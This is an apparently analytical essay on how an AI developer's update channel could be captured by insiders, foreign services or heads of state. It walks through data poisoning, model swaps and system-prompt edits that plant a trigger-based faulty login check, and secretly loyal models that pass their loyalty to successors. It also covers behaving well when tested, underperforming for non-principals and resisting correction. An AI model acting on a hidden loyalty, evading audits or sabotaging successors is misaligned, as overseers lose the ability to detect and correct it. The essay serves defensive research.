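# The AI model update channel as a target for insiders, hackers and coup plotters

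## How a deployed AI model is changed, and who can change it

The update channel of an AI model is the set of systems, credentials and people through which its developer changes the model, or the product around it, after the public has started using it. A large language model is a program that produces text from patterns learned in training. Most users don't have their own copy. When they type into a website or app such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, their text goes to computers that the developer runs or rents, and the version in service there produces the answer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2025, all starting from the same default personality.

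When OpenAI changes that default, it changes for everyone who uses it, usually without their doing anything. This is useful when something has gone wrong, but someone who captured the channel, or who already controlled it and used it for private ends, could reach the same people in the same way. Engineers call a part a single point of failure if its loss or capture brings down everything that depends on it. Whether the update channel is one depends first on how it works.

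### What a developer can alter after release

The "model" a user interacts with is a system of several parts. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists six that an operator can replace separately: the model itself, the standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools it may use, the documents from which the system retrieves facts, the supporting software, and a final step that can edit the text before the user sees it.

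A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and changing them is slow and requires a lot of testing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail. Staff train the model further, first on examples of good answers and then by rewarding the responses they prefer. They combine several separately tested adjustments into one candidate, which then takes automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced employees talk to it and judge whether it feels right. Safety evaluations follow, some of which can block a launch. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI presents the launch decision as the company's and names no person or committee behind it. In April 2025, it launched an update because the A/B results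 looked good, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The full rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day.

The system prompt is much easier to change than the model's weights. It consists of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the operator places before every conversation, and changing it requires no retraining. To blunt the effects of that April update, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on the Sunday night. It began restoring the old weights on the Monday, which took about 24 hours. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another quick reversal. After several weeks of internal testing, the company added a line limiting the length of answers in Claude Code, its programming tool, on 16 April 2026, and removed it on 20 April. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to that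 prompt, which suggests that its earlier testing was less thorough.

Safety filters are separate from the model's weights. Many are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a request or a draft answer and block it if it looks dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes them as one of several layers, alongside the refusals trained into the model and the later analysis of misuse, and the company reports strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026. A developer can retrain a filter without changing the model, but the new filter may not reach every service at once. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a change to the biology filter on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, took effect on Anthropic's own services on 6 August, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow.

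Routing rules determine which model answers. Flagged biology questions to Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 5 instead, and flagged hacking questions go to Opus 4.8, with a notice on the screen. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a comparable rule for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose high-risk traffic goes to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. Rerouting would also work without a notice. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that it would weaken some answers about building advanced AI models and would not tell the user when it did. Willison (2026) quotes the system card, the safety document published with the model, which proposed rewriting the prompt, using steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal state as it runs) and adding a small set of trained weights. After a hostile reaction, Anthropic switched within 48 hours to a visible change of model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*,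 a commentary on the forum LessWrong. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, refers to the earlier arrangement as an "initial version". The aim was defensible, but any developer could use these methods to serve selected requests from something other than the model it tested, without showing the user any sign of the change.

Finally, a developer can change the application around the model. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", the setting for how long the model works through a problem before answering, and on 7 April it reversed the change after users complained. Customers who used the same models through the API, the interface for other companies' software, were not affected. Changes of this kind go through the same checks as ordinary software. Anthropic says one such change passed code review by people and automated tools,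 several kinds of test, and a period of use by its own staff.

Lighter layers generally change faster and go through fewer tests designed specifically for AI behaviour. The evidence is two companies' explanations of their own mistakes, in which neither company identified who could have pushed a change alone.

### Where the copy runs

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on AI services, sorts deployments by who controls each part. In a hosted deployment, the provider controls the weights, the software that runs them and the interface. A business that builds on the API usually writes its own system prompt, which gives it a small update channel, but it has to trust the provider about which model it is using. A customer who buys through a reseller has to trust the reseller as well.

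In the second arrangement, the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits, often inside its own network. Zhou and colleagues find this common in finance, healthcare and government. The developer can supply a new version, but the customer chooses when to install it. This delays urgent repairs, but it also delays malicious updates, which gives the customer's administrators a chance to hear about trouble elsewhere before installing them. The customer also takes on an insider risk of its own, because its administrators can alter its copy of the model.

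The third case is a model whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, so the faulty version keeps running wherever people have not replaced it.

A model with no central update channel can still be tampered with. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) notes that such models are distributed as a bundle containing the weights, the settings for splitting text into pieces, and a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the format the model expects. Anyone who redistributes the bundle can alter the template. The researchers did this to plant working backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is present, in eighteen models without touching the weights. Copies on phones are also exposed. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes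 DeepPayload, a technique for inserting a malicious addition into a model after its maker has compiled and shipped it. In these cases the attacker has no way to change every copy at once. The nearest substitute is a supply-chain attack, which reaches many victims by compromising a supplier they all trust, such as a popular download site, though it affects only people who download the altered file.

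### The safety case for central patching

The best argument for keeping the power to change a model central is that the developer of a hosted model can fix a dangerous fault for every user with one repair. No outdated copies stay in use on machines that nobody maintains, and if the repair fails, the developer can roll back to an earlier approved version. Having one operator control the traffic also makes it far easier to do a staged rollout, which gives a change to a small share of users first and widens it if nothing goes wrong.

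A developer that hosts its model can suspend or change it for all users at once, but it cannot recall copies that users have downloaded. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June 2026, within days of the model's release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for all users. It then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

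It is less clear how much danger the recall averted. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but if it is right, the episode proves that the switch works and is little evidence that the recall saved lives or systems. The new filter used in the repair also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Still, a future model may have a far worse fault, and the ability to withdraw that model from everyone in an afternoon would then justify considerable inconvenience.

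### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

An attacker can use the same reach. In information security, defenders protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. For an AI system, confidentiality means keeping things such as the weights and users' conversations secret. Availability means that the service runs when people need it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise the system's behaviour. A thief who copies the weights breaches confidentiality but doesn't change the answers users get. The suspension of Fable 5 was a loss of availability. Someone who quietly alters the model breaches integrity, and may do so without exposing any secrets or interrupting the service.

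A change breaches integrity if it is either secret or unauthorized. OpenAI's April 2025 update went through the company's normal process, so it was a bad decision but not a breach. A change that a chief executive ordered and concealed would be a breach, even though nobody in the company had more authority to order it. "Insider" here therefore covers anyone who misuses legitimate access, from an engineer to the chief executive.

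Banerjee and Aarne think integrity gets too little attention. Companies already work on availability because outages cost them money, and the research institute RAND has set out a framework for keeping weights secret. Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for integrity. They divide attacks on integrity into two kinds.

Sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less able to carry out tasks, or more expensive to run. Benchmarks tend to reveal it, and developers can detect crude damage to the weights by comparing them with copies saved during training. In a separate essay, Banerjee cautions that an attack can make a model worse at real work without lowering its benchmark scores, and says he would not be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped the comparison with saved copies. The joint report acknowledges that states have little reason to sabotage models yet, but expects this to change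 if AI becomes central to weapons.

Subversion makes a model serve someone's interests. Its simplest form is a consistent political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A secret loyalty would be the hardest to find. This is a model's undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state (its principal) across many kinds of situations, without needing a trigger. People who worry about AI-assisted coups are most concerned about this form. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models can't scheme on a principal's behalf, but that models may be able to in the near future.

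Banerjee's essay casts doubt on the report's opening scenario, in which Chinese intelligence plants a backdoor in a coding model so that it writes flawed code across American industry. He thinks testing before release would quite plausibly expose a trigger that common. A rare trigger is easier to hide but does less damage, because it affects only the few files that contain it. This trade-off weakens if the attacker can also plant the trigger in chosen places, and it would not apply to a secret loyalty. But secret loyalties are dangerous only if training can reliably instil them and others would struggle to prove they were there. Banerjee finds both assumptions plausible but says he is fairly uncertain.

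### Three entry points

An entry point is the stage at which a harmful change gets in: before the company approves a version, between approval and serving, or after the model is in service. Suppose an attacker wants a popular coding assistant to write a faulty login check whenever a certain contractor's name appears in the file, and behave normally otherwise.

Before approval, the attacker would poison the training data with examples that pair the name with the faulty code. An outsider can try this by publishing text for developers to collect, but can't control whether it survives filtering. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The later, more selective stages of training mostly use private data, so the attacker needs inside access to poison them. *Trusting What You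 Cannot See* (2026) adds that an employee could delete the poisoned examples after training. The resulting model would go through every test in OpenAI's list and probably pass them all. The automated tests do not mention the contractor. The safety evaluations that can block a release mostly check whether a malicious user can extract something harmful, but here the user is the victim. People in the A/B test would like the assistant as much as before. The company would therefore approve the altered model, and every later check that the approved version is the one in service would pass.

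Suppose instead that the company trains and approves an honest model, but before it is served, an attacker with access to the deployment systems replaces its weights with a version trained elsewhere. This attack, called a model swap, bypasses all the tests above because they ran on a different file. As Banerjee notes, it also bypasses every defence of the training data. The company can catch a swap by comparing the hash of the file in service with that of the approved file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. A swap requires more of the attacker than poisoning does: a copy of the weights or a convincing imitation, the computing power to train it, and a way into production.

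The third route needs no training. Once the unaltered weights are in service, the attacker adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the model how to write login checks when the contractor's name appears. A rule that edits the model's finished answers would also work. The pre-release tests are over by then, and a hash of the weights still matches. Testing again would probably not help much either. When Su and colleagues hid a triggered instruction in the prompt of a small open model, its decisions on their ordinary test suite did not change, but 81% of its answers to prompts containing the trigger were harmful. They detected the change by comparing hashes that covered the prompt, but the comparison missed an alteration to a part they had left out.

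Banerjee and Aarne rank data poisoning as the main danger, name model swaps as a further concern and give prompt swaps a footnote. That order seems right for a foreign service working from outside, but doubtful for someone who already holds update credentials, since editing a prompt takes less time and fewer resources than corrupting a training run. Two safeguards apply especially to model and prompt swaps. Multi-party authorization requires several people to approve a change before it takes effect, and a transparency log is a public, append-only record that lets outsiders see which versions the company released. Both depend on the developer choosing to adopt them. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences for AI services and found that customers cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider without that provider's cooperation.

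## The theoretical argument that control of updates is a route to seizing power

Anyone who seizes power over a country needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the ministries running and workers to turn up. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, that very advanced AI could do these people's work and so remove the need to win them over. They use "coup" broadly, to include elected leaders who dismantle the limits on their own power as well as generals who storm the capital.

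Their report is about AI in general. Applied to the update channel, the argument has five premises:

1. A small number of people can change a model that is already in use.
2. Their change reaches every copy, or nearly every copy.
3. Governments, companies and armed forces come to depend on those copies for work that used to need many people's cooperation.
4. Whoever makes the change can hide it, and can have it take effect only under chosen conditions.
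5. When those conditions arise, all the copies act together for the same person.

If all five hold, one person could make a whole workforce obey them by altering one model. In the past, a coup leader would have had to persuade or frighten thousands of people separately.

How strong each premise must be depends on the plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel take strategic advice from the same AI system. A few officers hack into it and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coups often succeed because opponents believe resistance is hopeless, so the false message could help the coup succeed. The officers need to hide their change for only a few hours, and the plot doesn't require the system to control weapons or have its own aims. A loyalty planted years in advance, by contrast, would have to survive audits, retraining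 and the replacement of the model.

### Which premises hold in 2026

The premise about reach has the best support, at least for models that the developer hosts. It fails for downloaded models and is weaker where customers choose when to install a new version, as is common in government. A developer therefore can't push a change overnight to some of the institutions that matter most to a coup, though a hidden change could still reach them in an upgrade they choose to install.

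Plausibly, only a few people control the update channel, but OpenAI and Anthropic have explained their faulty updates without saying who could make such a change alone.

Institutions use AI a great deal, but that doesn't mean they depend on it. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. We can't tell from either figure whether an agency could carry on without its models. The replacement of soldiers and officials by AI is still a forecast, and a soldier who drafts memos with a chatbot can still refuse an order.

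Dependence on AI has gone furthest inside the AI companies. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, published by the safety organisation Apollo Research, that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the company's newly merged code. They use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of research, review and decisions to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

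Researchers have repeatedly trained models to have backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only in response to a trigger. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes small models with narrow secret loyalties that auditors mostly failed to detect by questioning the models. But Forethought judged in 2025 that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing would be very difficult, because the training took so much technical work.

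Copies of the same model with the same instructions tend to make the same kinds of choices, so one change can bias millions of answers in the same direction. It is much harder for copies to pursue a political aim together and adapt as events unfold, and nobody has demonstrated this. The argument as a whole is therefore a forecast, although its premises about reach and simple concealment already hold for many systems.

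### Three risk factors and the part updates play

Forethought identifies three developments that would make coups easier: AI workforces openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to very powerful AI.

A workforce of openly loyal AI systems would replace the people who might refuse, delay or leak an order. Leaders may push for one for everyday reasons, such as getting their policies carried out, before they have any thought of a coup. Designers also have to decide whom a system should obey, which is hard because a president or chief executive has legitimate authority, and two branches of government may disagree about what is legal. An update to the system's standing instructions can settle that question, but a later update can change the answer. Officials who accepted a system because it put the law above the minister could find a few weeks later that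 it puts the minister above the law.

Some of this loyalty may appear without any update. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models in settings where each reported to a human supervisor. The models slanted their recommendations toward the supervisor's personal interests without being told to, and still did so when instructed to be objective. This suggests that writing "be impartial" into a system prompt won't guarantee impartial service, although slanting business advice is very different from helping with a coup.

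Secret loyalties are the risk that depends most on tampering. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes a secret loyalty as one that nobody has disclosed to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short notice of the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. The closest real case may not meet that condition. xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions, but the company called this behavior unintended.

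*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains why the distinction matters to defenders. With an ordinary backdoor, such as the faulty login check, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the response, whereas with a secret loyalty the attacker supplies only an aim. The model has to work out who the principal is, what would help that person, whether it has a chance to help, and whether acting would reveal the loyalty. Because there is no fixed trigger, detection tools that search for one may find nothing. But a model that gives one person's interests special weight must represent that person differently from everyone else, and researchers can look for this difference.

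Kwon and colleagues place loyalties on two scales: how wide a range of situations sets them off, and how freely the model chooses what to do. The faulty login check is narrow on both. A model that looked for ways to help a particular general in every conversation would be broad on both, and existing experiments have hardly touched that region. The paper's research agenda has five parts:

- build harmless examples across the whole range, for study
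- test existing detection and removal methods on them
- find out which ways of instilling a loyalty actually work
- protect the monitoring systems, since an attacker could corrupt those too
- learn to find and remove a loyalty in a finished model

Exclusive access means that a few people can use much stronger AI than everyone else. Forethought expects this to happen between companies, as costs rise and the leader pulls away, and within them, as executives demand unrestricted versions that their staff can't use. Someone who controls updates can create this gap by deciding who gets which version. A chief executive could use a model without safeguards while giving the board, the auditors and political opponents a weaker one. A secretly loyal model could have the same effect with no visible difference between versions, by working at full strength for the person it is loyal to and underperforming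 for others.

These developments also reinforce each other. Most importantly, AI researchers who openly obey one executive could build the secretly loyal models that the executive then sells to everyone else.

### A chief executive, a foreign service and a head of state

Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI company replaces its senior engineers with AI systems that follow any lawful instruction. Some of the remaining engineers ask for the systems to have ethical limits too, and management replies that limits would slow the work. The chief executive later tells the AI engineers to make the next model secretly loyal to him. Forethought points out that doing so may not be illegal, so a rule that the AI engineers must obey the law might not stop them. The company then releases the model as a routine upgrade. Defence contractors use it to design drones and communication networks, and the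 model builds the same loyalty into those systems.

In the report's own version, the US government puts a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of all frontier AI development in 2030. At first, Reeves is driven by a fear many people would share, that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon. No outside organisation can find the backdoors because his project has left all competitors behind. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House.

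The early steps of this plot take place inside one organisation and require AI that can do most of the organisation's research. The later steps also require an army that has given autonomous systems control of weapons without keeping an independent way to stop them. Part of the army could be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

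In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario for late 2028, Chinese intelligence operatives outside an AI company trick its employees into giving up their credentials, then study how the company filters its training data. They fill public code repositories with poisoned examples that will pass the filters, and the company collects them. To keep the backdoor from activating during testing, the operatives can require two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and a company name that would never come up in the developer's tests. The faults that the company's AI tool then adds to code look like ordinary programming errors. The company discovers the tampering nine months later, when every system that the tool helped to update is suspect.

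These operatives already have staff credentials and use them mainly to look around. If the credentials also opened the update channel, they could swap the model or edit its prompt within a day, instead of hoping that their poisoned examples survived into the next training run. But they would leave traces in the company's systems, and a state caught breaking in risks retaliation. Planting poisoned text on a public website is easier to deny. Either method would give the service access to banks, power grids and weapons, but to install a government it would need local allies, or control of enough military systems to disable them at the decisive moment. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a drone that works normally until it detects a certain marking and then fails to attack.

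A head of state who commands the developer may not need secrecy. In a hypothetical case, a president has cited national security to bring frontier AI development under a government agency, whose models do much of the work of ministries, prosecutors and the electoral commission. The president orders an update that puts presidential directives first and reduces the legal checks to a minimum. Officials resign and newspapers object, but the courts let it go ahead. Forethought describes how such a leader might use AI to win elections with targeted messages, prosecute opponents selectively, and stage a cyberattack that appears to come from abroad as a pretext for emergency powers.

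Without the AI workforce, the president would have had to persuade or replace thousands of officials, any of whom might have refused. An independent developer could still have declined to make the change or insisted on the terms of its contract. A president who has the AI workforce and commands its developer faces neither obstacle. The same applies to the armed forces. A commander-in-chief can reasonably argue that military systems should obey him, and designers under wartime pressure may not decide what those systems should do when his orders break the law.

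### Which attackers are most likely

Banerjee and Aarne rank the possible attackers by likelihood. They put nation-states first, because these have money, skill, a strategic motive and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. They consider insiders moderately likely to attack, since the threat of prosecution deters them but legitimate access makes success easier. The paper singles out executives, who can override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. It also rates terrorist groups moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed, since most could manage only crude poisoning of public data. Criminals rank low because ransomware pays better. The paper also lists misaligned AI, meaning AI that has acquired aims its developers did not intend, but gives no likelihood for it. Banerjee and Aarne think present models probably lack the ability to tamper with a successor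 for their own ends.

Forethought ranks the candidates differently, with leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk for secret loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne ask who might tamper with a model for any reason, and foreign states have many reasons, including espionage and sabotage. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask who could use tampering to take control of a country, and spending years inside the company helps with that. Banerjee, writing alone about secret loyalties, is mainly concerned about both company leaders and states. Nobody has a record of such attacks, so all of these rankings are judgements based on motive and opportunity.

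Banerjee and Aarne's list also omits an American president who misuses an American developer, because its nation-states are all adversaries of the United States. The omission is understandable in a report on foreign threats, but such a president would have less need to break in than any attacker on the list.

### How a loyalty could pass to the next model

Companies replace their models often, so a model tampered with today probably won't still be in use when AI runs an army. Its loyalty would matter in a coup years away only if it reached later models. This could happen as companies use more AI in AI research, because a tampered model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build.

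A company might use its current model to write training code, choose and filter the data for the next model, and score that model's answers during training. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies are close to handing over all of this work. A secretly loyal model could add training examples that favour its principal, or reward answers that do. It could also help test the new model and report that nothing was wrong. The new model would be more capable and would do the same to its successor, so the attacker would need access only once, at the beginning. Pistillo and colleagues call the equivalent process for accidentally acquired aims a "misalignment cycle".

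The poisoned data might look harmless. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which researchers told one model to love the United Kingdom and collected its answers to general questions. They removed every obvious reference to the country and trained a model from a different company on what remained. The second model still came to favour the UK. Even a filter designed with full knowledge of the attack failed to stop it. However, naming the UK as a favourite country is very different from secretly plotting on its behalf, and nobody knows whether the method can produce the latter.

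Each handover could also fail. If each had an independent 90% chance of success, the loyalty would survive five handovers only 59% of the time. Ordinary training might also gradually remove it within a single generation. In Banerjee's example, an attacker plants a loyalty in month nine of a year-long training run and then has to make sure that the last three months don't erase it, perhaps by training the model to resist correction and to behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. Planting the loyalty at the end of the run wouldn't solve the problem, because developers keep adjusting models after release. Someone with permanent control of the update channel can restore the loyalty after each adjustment, which an intruder who gets in only once can't do.

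Because a loyal model has to pass its loyalty on to a successor, defenders also have a specific place to watch. The model could favour its principal in many small ways in ordinary conversation, but it can influence a successor only through the training data, code, scoring, weights or instructions that shape the new model. A company can log and restrict access to all of these. The logs will help only if the systems that read them are trustworthy, and the loyalty may already have spread to those systems too.

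### Obstacles and easier routes

Banerjee and Aarne largely accept the objection that present models are too weak to act on a loyalty. Banerjee sets three conditions for catastrophe: the attacker can train the intended loyalty, the model can hide it, and the model is capable enough, and well enough placed, to use it. He thinks the first is met or nearly met, and he is least sure of the second. He expects the third to be met when AI can do AI research by itself, and he expects a sensible attacker to wait until then. This is a fair reply, but it makes the argument hard to test now, because both believers and sceptics would expect no such attack yet. Models already take some harmful actions on their own initiative. Pistillo and colleagues report that misaligned agents tried to hack government websites and outside companies in 2026, though nobody has suggested that the agents were acting for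 a hidden principal.

A second objection is that someone would notice a plot, because training a large model involves many people. Their involvement is probably the best protection at present, but it is shrinking. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of those, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They calculate that people review about one in a million of all records, or fewer. AI agents "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

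At the companies in question, chief executives, chief scientists, safety officers and committees still decide whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. Having people make these decisions offers little reassurance if one of them is the plotter.

Competition could also limit the damage. If the army buys models from three companies, a loyalty in one company's models gives its principal a third of the army at most, and the other companies' models might catch the disloyal ones misbehaving. Forethought recommends buying from several providers for this reason, and warns that a single national AI project would create a single point of failure. But several suppliers may offer less variety than they appear to. If they all use the same company's AI to design their products, a loyalty in that AI could spread to all of them. And in the false-advice scenario, most officers used the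 best of several AI advisers on the market. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will eventually pull well ahead, leaving no equal to check it against.

An attacker may also have easier options than the update channel, such as publishing poisoned text for developers to collect. But Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether that could instil anything as precise as a secret loyalty. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* gives one reason for doubt, which is that a loyalty probably takes far more poisoned data than a simple backdoor, since the model has to learn what would help the principal in situations the attacker never described. A filter is more likely to catch poisoned data when there is more of it.

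Leaders can give an AI open orders more easily than they can tamper with its updates. A president whose AI workforce already obeys him has no need to tamper with it, and a chief executive with sole use of a very capable model could ask it for a plan to seize power. I expect a cautious leader to prefer orders that look lawful to tampering, which would prove bad intent if anyone discovered it.

The update channel matters most to people who lack open authority over the institutions they want to control, such as an executive seeking command of the army.

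### Comparison with accidental misalignment

Researchers already worry that a model could acquire hidden aims by accident during training. Banerjee argues that deliberate loyalties should be easier to defend against than accidental ones. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly argues that a loyalty's specific principal gives defenders a starting point.

Banerjee gives five reasons. Defenders can carry out the attack on a test model to learn what traces it leaves, though he considers this reason weak because there may be no useful traces. They can also read what people ask the AI researchers to do, because an attacker who delegates the work has to describe it in fairly plain language. Tampering at one company is unlikely to coincide with tampering at its rivals, whereas a flaw in standard training methods could affect them all. Catching a human attacker can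 end that person's access for good, while an accidental fault may come back in the next training run. Finally, the list of plausible principals is short. He counts about 25 who deserve close attention, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with the right access.

Even a short list takes work to check, because testing for loyalty to one person means comparing the model's behaviour across many situations and separating favouritism from chance, whereas testing a suspected trigger means running one input. Banerjee's comparison also seems to understate the difficulty for defenders when the attacker is an executive, who could read the audit plan, switch off the logging or choose the auditors. None of this happens with an accidental fault. He does say that senior executives may be able to bypass monitoring, and he isn't confident that companies have the necessary safeguards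 in place.

### The channel as the means of repair

An honest developer that discovers a secret loyalty in its model needs the update channel to remove it. If the company had made its models impossible to change after release, the loyalty would remain. Rules that slow an attacker, such as multi-party authorization, can also slow this repair.

Repair depends on having a clean version to return to. If a hidden loyalty has passed through several generations of models, the last clean one may be far less capable than the one customers rely on, and the developer may have used tampered models to build its testing tools. Repair also depends on who controls the update channel. The company's leaders have every reason to undo the damage from a break-in by a foreign intelligence service, but if the chief executive planted the loyalty, the attacker is also the person with the power to order the repair.

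Separating the power to stop a system from the power to change it would help with this. Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should have a remote off switch under human control, built from fixed code so that it works whatever the AI model does. Several independent bodies could hold such a switch without being able to make the weapons serve them. A plotter who held one would still be dangerous, because a plotter doesn't need to command every unit. In another of the report's scenarios, a president hacks the army's AI systems, disables some of them and uses the rest to impose martial law.

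## What attacks on ordinary software updates have shown

Nobody has yet caught anyone planting a secret loyalty through an AI company's updates, so the best evidence on how such an attack might go comes from ordinary software. Software makers have sent out updates for decades, and attackers have taken over the update channel several times. The table lists five cases, all deliberate except the CrowdStrike outage, and counts time from the first bad release.

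| Case | Where the change got in | Reach | Time to discovery | Control that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc (NotPetya), 2017 | The supplier's own systems | Businesses across Ukraine, then companies abroad | Over ten weeks | Security of the supplier's servers |
| SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | The system that builds the product from its source code | Up to 18,000 customers, fewer than 100 of them exploited | About eight months | Signing, which covered a file already altered |
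| XZ Utils, 2024 | A trusted maintainer's release | Mostly test versions of Linux | About five weeks | Trust in one maintainer |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | The supplier's own mistake | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Almost immediate | An automatic check with a bug, and release to everyone at once |
| Notepad++, 2025 | The company hosting the update server | Selected users among millions | Up to six months | An updater that barely checked what it downloaded |

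### SolarWinds and the genuine signature

Orion is a program that large organisations use to monitor and manage their computer networks. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reports in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) that intruders broke into Orion's maker, the Texas company SolarWinds, as early as January 2019. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* adds that the intruders studied the company's systems for at least nine months. In October 2019 they tested whether they could insert code into Orion.

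A build system turns the source code that programmers write into the program that customers run. The attackers tampered with SolarWinds' build system and left the stored source code unchanged. CrowdStrike, one of the security companies that SolarWinds hired, analyzed the method in *SUNSPOT*. A hidden tool on the build server checked every second whether a build of Orion had started. When one had, the tool confirmed that a particular source file was exactly the version the attackers had prepared for, because a mismatch could have made the build fail and led the developers to investigate. It then replaced the file with a version containing a backdoor, waited for the build to finish, and restored the original.

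SolarWinds then signed the tampered update. A digital signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since. *What You Need to Know About the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, from the security training organisation SANS, takes the view that nobody had stolen the company's certificate. The signature was genuine, so customers who checked it would have found nothing wrong. A model swap could succeed in the same way if it happened before the developer computed the hash of the approved file.

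Customers could download the bad updates from late March to early June 2020. A security firm found the first evidence in November, and in December FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) made the technical details public. SC Media reported that two customers had contacted SolarWinds' support staff earlier about problems that, in hindsight, seemed to come from the attack.

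### Why the attackers used so little of their access

SolarWinds counted 18,000 customers who downloaded an affected version, a figure that news reports often gave as the number of organisations hacked. Some of these customers never installed it. Others installed it on servers with no internet connection, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. Of the rest, SolarWinds estimates from a sample of internet address records that the attackers went on to hack fewer than 100. GAO reports that nine federal agencies were among the victims. SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, but Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021) found the same pattern in Microsoft's own data, where most of the infected machines had contacted the attackers' first address and then done very little.

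FireEye reconstructed from the code how the attackers chose their victims. After installation the backdoor did nothing for 12 to 14 days. It then checked that the computer belonged to an organisation's network and looked for security tools that might expose it. Next it sent out what looked like an ordinary internet address lookup, with the name of the organisation's network encoded inside. The attackers could then reply with an instruction to make contact for further orders, or shut the backdoor down permanently.

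The attackers were so selective partly because each use of a backdoor gives someone a chance to notice it, and one discovery exposes the whole operation. If, for illustration, each victim had an independent 1% chance of finding the intruders, the attackers would have a 37% chance of being undetected after 100 victims, but less than a 1% chance after 500. Microsoft concluded that the attackers considered the Orion backdoor "too valuable to lose". When they wanted to do more on a victim's network, they installed a separate tool and arranged for an unrelated Windows process to start it, so that anyone who found the tool would not be led back to Orion. They also prepared a different version of the tool for each machine, so one victim's discovery gave the others little to search for.

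Microsoft estimates that the attackers spent about a month choosing victims and preparing tools for them. In June 2020 they removed their code from SolarWinds' build system, perhaps because they already had enough interesting targets. They were spies, who want to keep reading other people's files for as long as possible and gain nothing from breaking things. GAO points out that the same access would have allowed much more destructive operations.

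An attacker with a backdoor in a popular AI model would have the same reason to use it rarely. Few users would then see any harm, so the small number of complaints would be a very poor guide to how many people the attacker could reach. But labour might limit the attacker less. If the model were capable enough to recognise valuable targets and deal with each one by itself, the attacker wouldn't need a month of preparation. No current evidence shows that a model can do this secretly and reliably.

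### NotPetya and the attacker who wants to be noticed

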